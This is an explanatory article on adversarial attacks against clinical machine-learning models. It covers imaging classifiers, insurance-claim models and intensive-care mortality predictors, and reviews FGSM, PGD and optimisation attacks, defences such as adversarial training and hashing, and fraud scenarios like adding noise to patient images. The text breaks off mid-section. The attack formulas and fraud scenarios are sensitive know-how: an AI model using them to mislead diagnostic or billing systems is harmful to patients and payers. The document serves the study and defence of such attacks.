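# Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning: how small input changes mislead clinical models built on health records and connected devices

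## Clinical prediction models, their inputs and how small changes mislead them

An adversarial attack on a medical machine-learning system is a deliberate change to the data behind a clinical prediction, made to cause a wrong prediction. Clinical prediction models are programs that use data collected by staff and devices to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of dying in hospital or of having a disease. Developers fit these models to the records of thousands of earlier patients. A model that is accurate on ordinary patients can still fail on an input that differs only slightly from one it handles correctly.

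*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces adversarial attacks to work by the computer scientists Kearns and Li in 1988. Studies in 2004 then showed that chosen inputs could mislead spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks, which are models built from many layers of weighted sums. Most research since then has used photographs. Health data raise the same problem, but they are more varied, and it is harder to decide which changes are small.

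### What the models take in

Models for intensive care often work on a grid of measurements over time. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid with 19 rows, one for each vital sign or laboratory test, and 48 columns, one for each hour. The grid represents each patient as 912 numbers, such as the sodium level at hour 40.

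Other models use a sequence of diagnosis codes, the standard labels that hospitals attach to each visit for records and billing. Each code is either present or absent. A device signal such as a heart tracing is a series of voltages, often hundreds per second. An image is a grid of brightness values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them. Clinical notes are free text, which a language model processes as a sequence of words and word fragments.

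### One reading on its way to a decision

Suppose a clip-on sensor measures a patient's blood oxygen at 91%. Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020) treat 94% and above as normal. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, describes how such a reading moves through a connected system. The sensor converts an electrical signal into a digital value and sends it by short-range radio to a phone or watch. The phone passes it to a database. A central processor combines it with readings from other devices and runs the model, which might class the patient's oxygen level as abnormal. The system can then act on its own, for instance by giving a new dose of medicine, and it also sends the result to a doctor, who may change the treatment.

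If someone changes the 91 to a 97 at any point before the model runs, the patient can get the wrong care even if every later step works as designed.

Data cleaning can remove some alterations before they reach a model. Before training their model, Sun and colleagues filled gaps in the records with averages and replaced extreme values with an earlier reading, so a crude change to one number could disappear. Researchers usually ignore this difficulty in experiments. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that researchers commonly assume, often without stating it, that the attacker can edit the model's input directly. For a hospital, this assumption favors the attacker, because the input has gone through several cleaning steps.

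### Terms for the attacks

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, for example by changing the oxygen reading. A poisoning attack alters the data from which the model learns, so that the finished model is faulty. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which makes the model malfunction only when its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call anything in between grey-box, such as when an attacker knows the design of a network but not its weights. Although white-box access to a hospital system may seem unlikely, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming it when testing a defence, because secrecy tends not to last and a model that withstands an attacker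 with full knowledge will also withstand one with less.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to produce any wrong output, while in a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one. Newaz and colleagues give the example of a patient with high blood pressure. The attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any other diagnosis, and targeted if the attacker wants the system to report an abnormal oxygen level. When a model has only two outputs, such as "will survive" and "will die", the two kinds of attack are the same because only one output is wrong, though the direction of the error still matters a great deal to the patient.

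### What counts as a small change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that makes the model err and stays within a stated limit, called the perturbation budget. Researchers use several measures to set this limit. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and ℓ0 is the number of entries changed, regardless of size. Many papers on images also use the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs.

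The largest change to any one pixel value is a sensible measure of how much an image has been altered. An ordinary digital image stores 256 levels of brightness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of a leading image classifier by shifting every value by about one level, which is too little for a person to see.

Sun and colleagues rescaled each measurement so that its lowest recorded value became 0 and its highest became 1, because the measurements have different ranges and perhaps different tolerance for change. A shift of 0.1 is then a tenth of the recorded range. If sodium ran from 125 to 155 mmol/L, that shift would be 3 mmol/L, while the healthy range is only about 10 mmol/L wide. A shift of 0.01 would be 0.3 mmol/L, which would usually disappear in rounding because laboratories tend to report sodium in whole numbers.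 The same rescaled shift can therefore be clinically noticeable for one test and too small to record for another.

The smallest possible change to a set of diagnosis codes is one whole code, which can greatly change what the record claims about a patient's health. Sun and colleagues warn that adding hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who had neither amounts to inventing a new illness. For inputs that record only whether something is present or absent, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting the altered entries. This count is a poor measure of changes to text, where deleting the word "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the meaning.

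Altering a health record can also produce one that could not exist. Clipping a pixel to the range 0 to 255 is easy, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, but measurements in a health record depend on one another. For example, diastolic blood pressure cannot exceed systolic. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks borrowed from image research produced impossible inputs when researchers applied them to network traffic, which has similar internal rules.

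### A worked example

Consider an imaginary model that predicts death in hospital from three rescaled inputs, say lactate, albumin and heart rate, with weights of 1.5, −2.0 and 0.8. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns this score into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A patient with a score of −0.3 has a risk of 43%. If the hospital raises an alert at 50%, this patient does not trigger it.

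An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.1 can raise the score by increasing the inputs with positive weights and decreasing the one with a negative weight. Raising lactate by 0.1 adds 0.15 to the score, lowering albumin by 0.1 adds 0.20, and raising heart rate by 0.1 adds 0.08. Together these changes add 0.43, which brings the score to 0.13 and the risk to 53%, and the alert sounds.

The best attack depends on how the changes are limited. The three shifts above total 0.3. If only the total is limited, an attacker would apply all 0.3 to albumin, which has the heaviest weight. That adds 0.6 to the score and gives a risk of 57%. Under this limit, one large change raises the risk more than three small ones, but a nurse might notice it.

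The effect of an attack also depends on the patient's starting risk. A patient with a score of −2.0 has a risk of 12%, and the first attack would raise it only to 17%. A high rate of successful attacks may therefore mean that many patients were already close to the threshold.

### How an attacker finds the change

In the example the attacker reads the best direction off the weights. A neural network has no single weight for each input, and the effect of raising lactate can depend on everything else in the record. But anyone with white-box access can calculate the slope at a particular patient: how fast the model's error grows as each input rises. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

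x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input and x′ the altered one. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct answer y, and θ is the model's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each input. Taking the sign keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, and ε is the largest permitted shift. If the correct answer for the patient above is survival, the formula gives the pattern up, down, up. The method is exact for logistic models like this one but approximate for neural networks, because their slopes change as the input moves.

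Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that by taking many short steps and recalculating the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which moves any entry that a step carries beyond the budget back to the nearest permitted value. When Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around individual images, it kept ending at similar levels of loss. They took this as evidence that other attacks based on slopes would rarely do much better. FGSM is a weaker test, and Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it alone because some defences stop it almost completely but fail against repeated steps.

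Both methods fix the budget and look for the most damaging change within it. An optimisation attack turns this around and looks for the smallest change that produces the wanted error. In general form, it minimises

distance(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

where g is a penalty that stays positive until the model gives the output the attacker wants, and c sets how heavily the penalty counts. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed the best-known version. At the time a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack defeated it. Measuring distance by the total shift favours changes to a few entries, which is why Sun and colleagues chose a version of this attack for intensive-care records.

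None of these methods requires access to the model's internals. An attacker who can see the predicted risk can estimate the slopes by making small changes to the inputs. In the example, raising lactate by 0.01 raises the risk by 0.37 percentage points, raising albumin by the same amount lowers it by 0.49, and raising heart rate increases it by 0.20. Four queries, including the original, are enough to learn the direction of attack. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks score-based. Decision-based attacks need only the final label. The first such attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

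The difficulty of such attacks depends on how many queries they need. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 100,000 queries for one input was not unusual, while Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by training a substitute model, attacking that, and using the same altered input on the target. These transfer attacks often work because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

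### Why random error usually does less

Clinical data contain many errors, so a useful model must tolerate readings that are slightly off. But good performance on noisy data gives little protection against changes an attacker has chosen to mislead the model.

If every input to the three-input model shifts by 0.1 in a random direction, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Only one of them, the attacker's, raises the score by more than the 0.3 needed to set off the alert. In the others, the shifts partly cancel or lower the score. If each error is instead a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance of setting off the alert is about 2%. A machine that reads every input 0.1 too high raises the score by only 0.03, because the increase in albumin offsets most of the effect of the other two inputs.

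The gap between chosen and random changes widens as the number of inputs grows. If a model has n inputs whose weights all have size m, an attacker who shifts each input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε·m·n. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by ε·m·√n, so the attacker's advantage is about √n. For 912 inputs with weights of 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, a chosen change moves the score by 0.91 and a random one typically by 0.03. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root rule also holds for nonlinear models, as long as the boundary between outputs does not curve too sharply. They also showed that an attacker who searches only a random hundredth of the available dimensions still finds a misleading change, only ten times larger than the smallest one.

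Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In the median pair, a chosen change could flip the classification of about 90% of the test images. The researchers then gave each of these images 2,000 random changes up to twice as large as the chosen ones, and only 0.17% of the images flipped even once. When the random changes were up to ten times as large as the chosen ones, 41% did.

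The attacker's advantage shrinks for inputs very close to the boundary, where nearly any disturbance has an even chance of changing the output. For a patient with a score of −0.01, ordinary laboratory error could change the output even without an attacker.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training as a min-max problem:

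min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change δ, within the permitted set S, that makes the loss for each patient as large as possible. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to make that worst-case loss small on average (E) over all patients. In practice the two alternate, with each round attacking the current model and then training it on the altered inputs.

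In the logistic example, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 4.3 = 0.43. Training against this change pushes the model to keep patients' scores more than 0.43 from the threshold on the correct side, or to use smaller weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early form of adversarial training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misread 89.4% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), compared with 17.9% for the adversarially trained network. Two networks trained with different kinds of random noise still misread 86.2% and 90.4%. Sutton and colleagues also found that training on large random noise barely reduced vulnerability and sharply lowered accuracy.

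Results are less encouraging against stronger attacks. With PGD in the inner step, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy under attack on the digits and 46% on CIFAR-10. Those figures date from 2017, but the method still has the same drawbacks. Training takes far longer because every round includes an attack, the network has to be larger, and accuracy on unaltered data usually falls. In a hospital, that loss of accuracy would affect predictions for all patients, whether or not their data had been attacked. The protection also extends only to the set S, so training a model to withstand a shift of 0.1 in every laboratory value does not protect it against an extra diagnosis code.

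### Accuracy drop, success rate and the denominator

Studies report the effect of an attack mainly as an accuracy drop, in percentage points, or as a success rate, the share of attempted inputs whose prediction changes as the attacker wanted. Newaz and colleagues used accuracy drop for untargeted attacks and success rate for targeted ones, so their two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

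An attack's reported success rate depends on which patients and errors are counted. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and an attack makes it wrong about 450 of those 900. Accuracy falls from 90% to 45%. The success rate is 50% among patients the model first got right, or 45% among all patients. Counting every wrong prediction after the attack, including the 100 that were already wrong, gives 55%. A researcher who attacked only the 300 patients nearest the threshold and flipped the predictions for 270 of them could report 90%. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the model must first be right for an attack to count as successful. Sun and colleagues attacked only correctly classified patients.

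Mistakes over this have affected published comparisons. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019), a draft, examined a system for ranking attacks and defences. One attack had worked on only 134 of 1,000 images against an undefended model. The platform tested a defended model on only those 134 and reported 61.2% accuracy. A second attack had worked on all 1,000 images, and the defended model scored 83.7% on those. The first attack looks stronger, but the platform had not tested the defended model against it on the other 866 images.

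A success rate also means little without the attack's budget, which is the limit on how much it can change the input. An attacker with no limit can always succeed, for example by replacing one patient's data with another's, so for unlimited attacks Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change instead. For limited attacks, they recommend plotting the success rate against the budget. A low success rate may also only mean that the attack was weak. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced a test that runs four different attacks on each input and counts a success if any of them works.

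For rare outcomes, overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. About 11% of the patient records in Sun and colleagues' data ended in death. An attack that made a model miss all of these deaths, and changed nothing else, would lower its accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points.

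## Medical images and insurance claims: Finlayson and colleagues, 2018 and 2019

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a program that looked for eye damage from diabetes, the first that could diagnose a disease from images without a clinician's input. Four days later Samuel Finlayson, then training in medicine and research at Harvard and MIT, and three colleagues posted a paper describing successful attacks on a similar program and two others. In 2019 Finlayson and a partly different group published a policy article in *Science* about who might want to use such attacks. Some later accounts credit that article with experiments that neither group ran.

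### Three image classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) built their own versions of three well-known medical models. The first uses photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist. The second detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays, and the third distinguishes melanoma from benign moles in close-up photographs of skin. The images came from public collections, and the group set aside about 12% of the retinal images and 15% of the others for testing.

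The group built all three models by taking ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ordinary photographs, and training it further on the medical images. To check that these were fair stand-ins, they compared them with published models on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The retinal model scored 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the published one. The skin model scored 0.86, compared with 0.91 to 0.94, and the X-ray model scored 0.94, compared with 0.90.

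The first attack used 20 steps of PGD to add noise and could change each pixel value by at most 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

The second attack pasted a visible patch over part of the image. PGD needs a new calculation for every image, but one patch can serve for all of them. The group searched for the patch p that maximises

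E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, L, T)) ]

A is the image x with the patch rotated and scaled by T and pasted on at location L, and P is the probability the model gives to the wrong label ŷ. E is the average over the training images, locations and transformations, so the patch should also work on new images and in any position. For comparison, the group made ordinary patches from the real images the model had most confidently assigned to the wrong class.

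Finlayson and colleagues ran each attack in a white-box and a black-box setting. In the black-box setting, they built the attack on a second ResNet-50 and transferred it to the target. This assumed that the attacker knew the target's design, so the setting was closer to grey-box.

| Accuracy on test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
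| Noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

With white-box noise, all three models misclassified every test image, and their average confidence was 100%, so a doctor could not have spotted the errors by looking for low-confidence predictions. Noise calculated on a different model reduced accuracy less, especially for the skin classifier, but that classifier's accuracy still fell by about 50 percentage points.

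The patches made from real images cut the X-ray model's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.54, so it could barely tell a collapsed lung from a healthy one. Its accuracy was still 92.1%, probably because most of the test X-rays showed no disease, and a model can be right about those by calling every X-ray healthy.

The experiments have several gaps. The group tested only one limit on the noise, so their results do not show how small a change would have misled the classifiers. They did not add random noise of the same size for comparison. They judged the altered images to be indistinguishable from the originals, but did not report showing them to radiologists or other specialists. They edited the model's input directly and tried no defence. By 2018 researchers already expected an undefended image classifier to fail against PGD, and the paper showed that accurate medical classifiers fail too.

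Finlayson, Chung and colleagues also gave reasons to expect medicine to be an easier target than, say, self-driving cars. Hospitals take X-rays in standard positions, so an attack on an X-ray doesn't have to work across the changing distances and light in which a car's camera sees a road sign. Most successful medical image models at the time came from a handful of pretrained networks, which makes transfer attacks easier. Hospital software is also slow to change, so a flaw in a widely used model could last for years. In 2013, most US hospitals still used the 1978 edition of the diagnosis codes, although the next edition had come out in 1990.

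### Later tests on medical images

Other researchers have since attacked models for mammograms, CT scans and COVID-19 X-rays. The reported damage varies widely, partly because some attacks alter the images more than others. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* summarises several of these studies. In one, FGSM reduced accuracy on mammograms by up to 30%, but a radiologist would probably notice the changes, because the structural similarity between the original and altered images fell below 0.2 (identical images score 1).

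In another of the studies, FGSM lowered a model's accuracy by 36%, while changing a single pixel lowered it by only 2–3%. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that single-pixel changes produced misleading images in nearly every type of medical dataset tried. These findings can both be true, because a one-pixel attack may work on a few images in every dataset and still have little effect on average accuracy.

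More recently, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) tested an attack on chest X-rays in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*. They trained DenseNet121, a network design from 2017, to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal, using 600 images for training and 150 for testing from a public collection of 85,318. A single-step attack with white-box access, which changed no pixel by more than 2.1% of the full range, reduced accuracy from 89.3% (134 images correct) to 62.0% (93 correct; 95% confidence interval 54.2% to 69.8%). Accuracy fell most on normal X-rays. The model classified 39 of 50 correctly before the attack and 21 after it, when it labelled 24 as non-COVID pneumonia.

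The limit on the change was nominally almost the same as in the 2018 experiments, where white-box noise reduced accuracy to zero. The models and images differ, but much of the gap probably comes from using one step instead of twenty. When Gabriel and Yusuf doubled the limit, the model's accuracy rose slightly, to 64.0%, which is a further sign that the attack was weak. A good attack should never do worse with a higher limit, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 4.3% can still change it by only 2.1%. The 62.0% is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a competent attacker.

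The model was trained on only 600 images, which it fitted perfectly by the fifth pass, and Gabriel and Yusuf acknowledge that a model trained on far more data might behave differently. Their paper gives the accuracy under attack as 61.3% in one place and 62.0% in another, a difference of one image.

Finlayson and colleagues tried to defend the model by blurring the altered X-rays, but accuracy fell further, to 34.7%. They did not report accuracy on blurred but otherwise unaltered X-rays, so the blur itself may have caused much of the loss. Taking a majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each image raised accuracy to 72.7%. They also describe a short round of adversarial training but give no result for it.

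Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that file compression and differences between scanners change pixels by similar amounts, and that models in clinics may therefore already be failing. Their experiment does not support this, because they tested only changes chosen to mislead the model.

### The *Science* article and its four illustrations

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) is a three-page article for doctors, lawyers and regulators, with no new experiment. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson explains that the project began with images because most of the prominent research was about them. The group then widened its scope because most machine learning in health care at the time was used by insurance companies to make first-pass decisions to approve or deny claims.

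The article illustrates four ways to change a model's output. The first is a real result from the 2018 experiments. A model correctly classifies a photograph of a mole as benign, with more than 99% confidence. When noise too faint to see is added to the photograph, the model classifies the mole as malignant with 100% confidence.

The second illustration shows a mole whose diagnosis changes from benign to malignant when the picture is rotated. The article cites earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, who found that rotation can mislead modern image networks. Finlayson's group did not report a rotation test on their own skin model. Rotation could plausibly mislead that model too, but they had trained it on images rotated by up to 360 degrees, which may have made it more resistant.

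The third concerns a model that reads clinical notes and estimates a patient's risk of opioid abuse. The original note mentions "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse", and the model rates the risk as high. When someone changes these to "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence", the model rates the risk as low. Finlayson and colleagues describe this model as hypothetical and cite an attack on other text classifiers to show that swapping synonyms can work. "Lumbago" is another name for low back pain, but abuse and dependence have separate diagnosis codes, so the second swap also changes the note's meaning.

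In the last illustration, an insurer denies a claim that lists metabolic syndrome, obesity and heart disease, then approves it after the biller replaces metabolic syndrome with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high blood fats. The example reflects a real practice. The website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse, and to bill for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome instead. But no one had found this combination by attacking a model, and the article does not test it on one. Other researchers later attacked models that read diagnosis codes.

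So only the mole with added noise shows an attack the group had carried out on a medical model. Press coverage soon blurred this distinction. Metz and Smith (2019) wrote in *The New York Times* that the researchers had found that rotating the image could change the diagnosis, and they presented the reworded notes as a finding too. They also described the noise as a change to a small number of pixels, but PGD can change every pixel slightly.

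*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) repeats the error, crediting the *Science* policy article with documenting attacks across "radiology, genomics, and clinical risk models". The article does not discuss genomics, and its only clinical risk model is the hypothetical one for opioids. By contrast, *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) attributes the image experiments to the 2018 paper and describes the *Science* article as mainly about possible future risks. Neither of the two papers by Finlayson and colleagues provides evidence that small changes mislead models built on health records.

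### Who would gain from an attack

The article mainly argues that medical payments create a motive for adversarial attacks. American insurers process billions of claims a year, and the codes on a claim determine whether they pay and how much. Doctors and hospitals want to maximise these payments, and some submit codes for more expensive services than they performed, which is called upcoding. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe the practice as rampant and put medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion. Insurers, who want to minimise payments, respond with automated fraud detectors, which increasingly use machine learning.

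The group expects each side to adapt to the other. Suppose an insurer will pay to remove a mole only if a melanoma classifier confirms that the surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer could then check that each picture belongs to the right patient, which is feasible because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. Adding noise to the right patient's photograph would get around that check, because it changes the model's output without altering the identifying features. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues had also written that a dermatologist could alter only borderline cases, where even a human expert could not say for certain that the result was wrong.

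Drug companies might have a similar motive, since an approved cancer drug can bring in more than a billion dollars within a few years. If regulators let an algorithm measure whether a treatment worked, for example by comparing scans from before and after, a company could add noise to the later scans. The 2018 paper also describes a hypothetical attack by an insurer. If the insurer were required to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could save money by altering mildly positive images so that the model missed the disease.

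Some attackers might be trying to help. The *Science* article describes a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid painkiller that an insurer's risk model would reject. The doctor could secure approval by adding certain phrases or billing codes to the record. The article treats this as ethically ambiguous, along with the case of a dermatologist who holds the camera at a helpful angle.

The evidence for these motives is much stronger than the evidence that anyone would act on them by attacking a model. Upcoding is common partly because it is easy. Someone willing to bill for work they did not do has no need to calculate noise, and a billing office that could learn about the model only from approvals and refusals would have to submit a real claim for every query. The case for expecting attacks would be stronger if insurers started to demand images and notes as proof, because false codes alone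 would no longer be enough. In 2019 this was still a prediction. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that no one had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center, where two of them worked, likewise wrote that such attacks had yet to have a significant impact outside research.

### Whether to act early or late

If the attacks have not happened yet, it may be too soon to regulate against them. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues compare the choice between acting now and waiting with the early design of the internet, whose engineers left many problems for users to solve once they arose. Their co-author Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, has called this the procrastination principle. Waiting keeps a system simple and flexible and avoids rules aimed at the wrong threat, but by the time attacks occur, hospitals may depend on vulnerable models that are hard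 to replace.

The group thought that refusing to allow any model until it resisted attacks might do more harm than good, because this would delay tools that could help millions of patients and adequate resistance was "not imminent". Known defences reduced accuracy, and an attacker needs only one attack that gets past them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality nevertheless summarised the article on its patient-safety website as suggesting that regulatory review include an assessment of resilience. The article says nothing that definite, and it predates the current US cybersecurity rules for medical devices.

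The group did propose smaller steps. US law already requires clinical laboratories to follow set procedures for handling samples, and regulators could extend those rules to data fed into a model. The group's main example was storing a hash of the data at the moment of capture.

### What a hash catches and what it misses

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. If one pixel changes by one brightness level, the string is completely different. A camera could hash each photograph when taking it and send the hash to secure storage. An investigator could later hash the file that reached the model and compare the two hashes.

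This would expose the noise on the mole image, however faint, even if nobody knew what attack had produced it. It would also expose a substituted photograph of another patient or an image altered by an insurer. Unlike adversarial training, it does not make the model less accurate on ordinary patients.

Hashing can only reveal changes made after an image is captured. The hashes will differ if a dermatologist rotates the file on a computer, but they will match if the dermatologist turns the camera before taking the picture, because the file is authentic. They will also match if there is a patch on the lens, and Finlayson, Chung and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that this kind of attack would defeat hashing. For notes and billing codes, there may be no earlier version to compare. A doctor who writes "lumbago" from the start has not altered anything, and a hash of the note would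 only confirm that the doctor wrote it.

Some practical problems remain even for images. Software often shrinks or compresses a picture before it reaches the model, and either step changes the hash, so the hospital would need to keep the original file and be able to repeat the processing. It would also have to store the hashes where people who can edit the images cannot replace them. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues noted that hospitals' record systems had no shared way of checking that a message had arrived unaltered, so much of this would have to be built from scratch. They also described a simpler alternative, in which an independent organisation would receive the raw images and run the model itself.

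### Workarounds

The writer Tom Slee objected that the people the article treats as attackers may be correcting a bad system. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) defines a workaround as an input designed to make a model correct a mistake, whereas an adversarial example is designed to make it commit one. Researchers can tell the two apart in a laboratory because they know the right answer for each case, but in a clinic the right answer is often unknown, and then the two can't be distinguished from the input alone.

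Slee's example comes from Ontario, where the government introduced a scoring system to decide who was entitled to welfare. Caseworkers learned to enter information in ways that produced the decisions they believed the law and the client's needs required. Slee argues that complex systems often depend on this kind of adjustment, and that American doctors already do the same with billing software. In the article's opioid prescription example, the phrases the doctor adds are a workaround by Slee's definition if the patient needs the drug and the model would wrongly refuse it.

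Slee concludes from this that hashing would stop workarounds along with attacks, and would turn doctors into supervised data-entry staff. The first claim is too strong. Most of the workarounds Slee has in mind involve the doctor's choice of words or codes while writing the record, so a hash taken afterward would not detect them. It would affect a doctor who changed a record after seeing the model's answer. Computed noise is also a poor way to correct a model, since it leaves a misleading file that other programs may read later.

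A later test can sometimes resolve the uncertainty about an individual case. For example, a laboratory can examine a mole after its removal. Hundreds of benign results after confident predictions of melanoma would be good grounds for investigating a dermatologist, although a single one would prove nothing about the dermatologist's honesty. Slee's objection is strongest in cases involving pain or the need for a drug, which no later test can settle.

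Slee also complains that the article mostly ignores the possibility that insurers will manipulate the system, and so adopts their point of view. This fairly describes its emphasis, although the 2018 paper had included the insurer that altered eye images. Who controls the safeguards matters because insurers that hold the hashes can use them to police doctors, while hashes held by an independent body would let a doctor show that an insurer had changed an image.

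Slee reads the article as recommending delay, which overstates its position. But the underlying worry is that if hospitals buy a model before anyone has worked out what it will take to supervise it, the model will look cheaper than it is when compared with a doctor. The 2018 paper offers some support, reporting that merely changing to a newer edition of the diagnosis codes cost large health centres up to $20 million each.

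## Which entries in an intensive-care record can flip a mortality prediction

The two papers by Finlayson and colleagues left open whether small changes also mislead models that use health records. In 2018 Sun and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care measurements. Changing about 3% of the record reversed the prediction for more than half of the patients whose survival the model had correctly predicted.

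The researchers wanted to identify readings that doctors and nurses should take particular care over, rather than to address security. They reasoned that if changing a few readings flips a prediction, an honest mistake in those readings could flip it too. The attack works, but it is much less clear that a doctor can learn anything useful about a patient from its results.

### The patients and the model

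The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymous records from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Sun and colleagues used 37,559 series of measurements, of which 4,153 (11.1%) ended with the patient's death. Each series covers six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 13 laboratory tests, including sodium, creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and PaCO2 (the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood).

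The median series lasted 32 hours. To fit every patient into a 48-hour grid, the group cut the earliest hours from longer series and added placeholder values to the start of shorter ones, so hour 48 is always the patient's last recorded hour. They filled each gap with the patient's own average for that measurement. All values are on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier.

The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The group split the patients into five parts and trained five versions, testing each on the part left out of its training. The five versions had an average AUROC of 0.909.

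The model's precision was only 0.41, so of the patients it predicted would die, 59% survived. It correctly predicted 81% of the deaths. Among 1,000 patients with 111 deaths, it would correctly predict about 90 deaths, miss 21 and give 129 false alarms.

The false alarms largely result from how the model was trained. Because deaths were rare, the group left out most of the survivors and trained the model on equal numbers of survivors and deaths, then tested it on the real proportions. A model trained this way overstates risk. If it is otherwise well calibrated, an output of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 11%, the average for all patients. A prediction of "dies" therefore means roughly "at higher risk than average", and many of the flips may have moved a patient's predicted risk from slightly below average to slightly above it.

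### What the attack minimises

The model produces two raw scores, called logits, one for survival and one for death, and predicts whichever outcome scores higher. The attack looks for an altered record X̃ that solves

min over X̃ of max{ Z(X̃)_y − Z(X̃)_ỹ , −κ } + λ‖X̃ − X‖₁

Here X is the original record, Z is the scores, y is the class the model currently predicts, and ỹ is the class the attacker wants.

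The first expression in the braces is the gap between the two scores. If survival scores 1.2 and death scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The attack shrinks this gap, and the prediction flips when the gap falls below zero.

The margin κ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack should push the record. Once the gap reaches −κ, lowering it further has no benefit. Sun and colleagues describe κ = 0 as the usual choice when the aim is a small change, which leaves the altered record just on the wrong side of the boundary.

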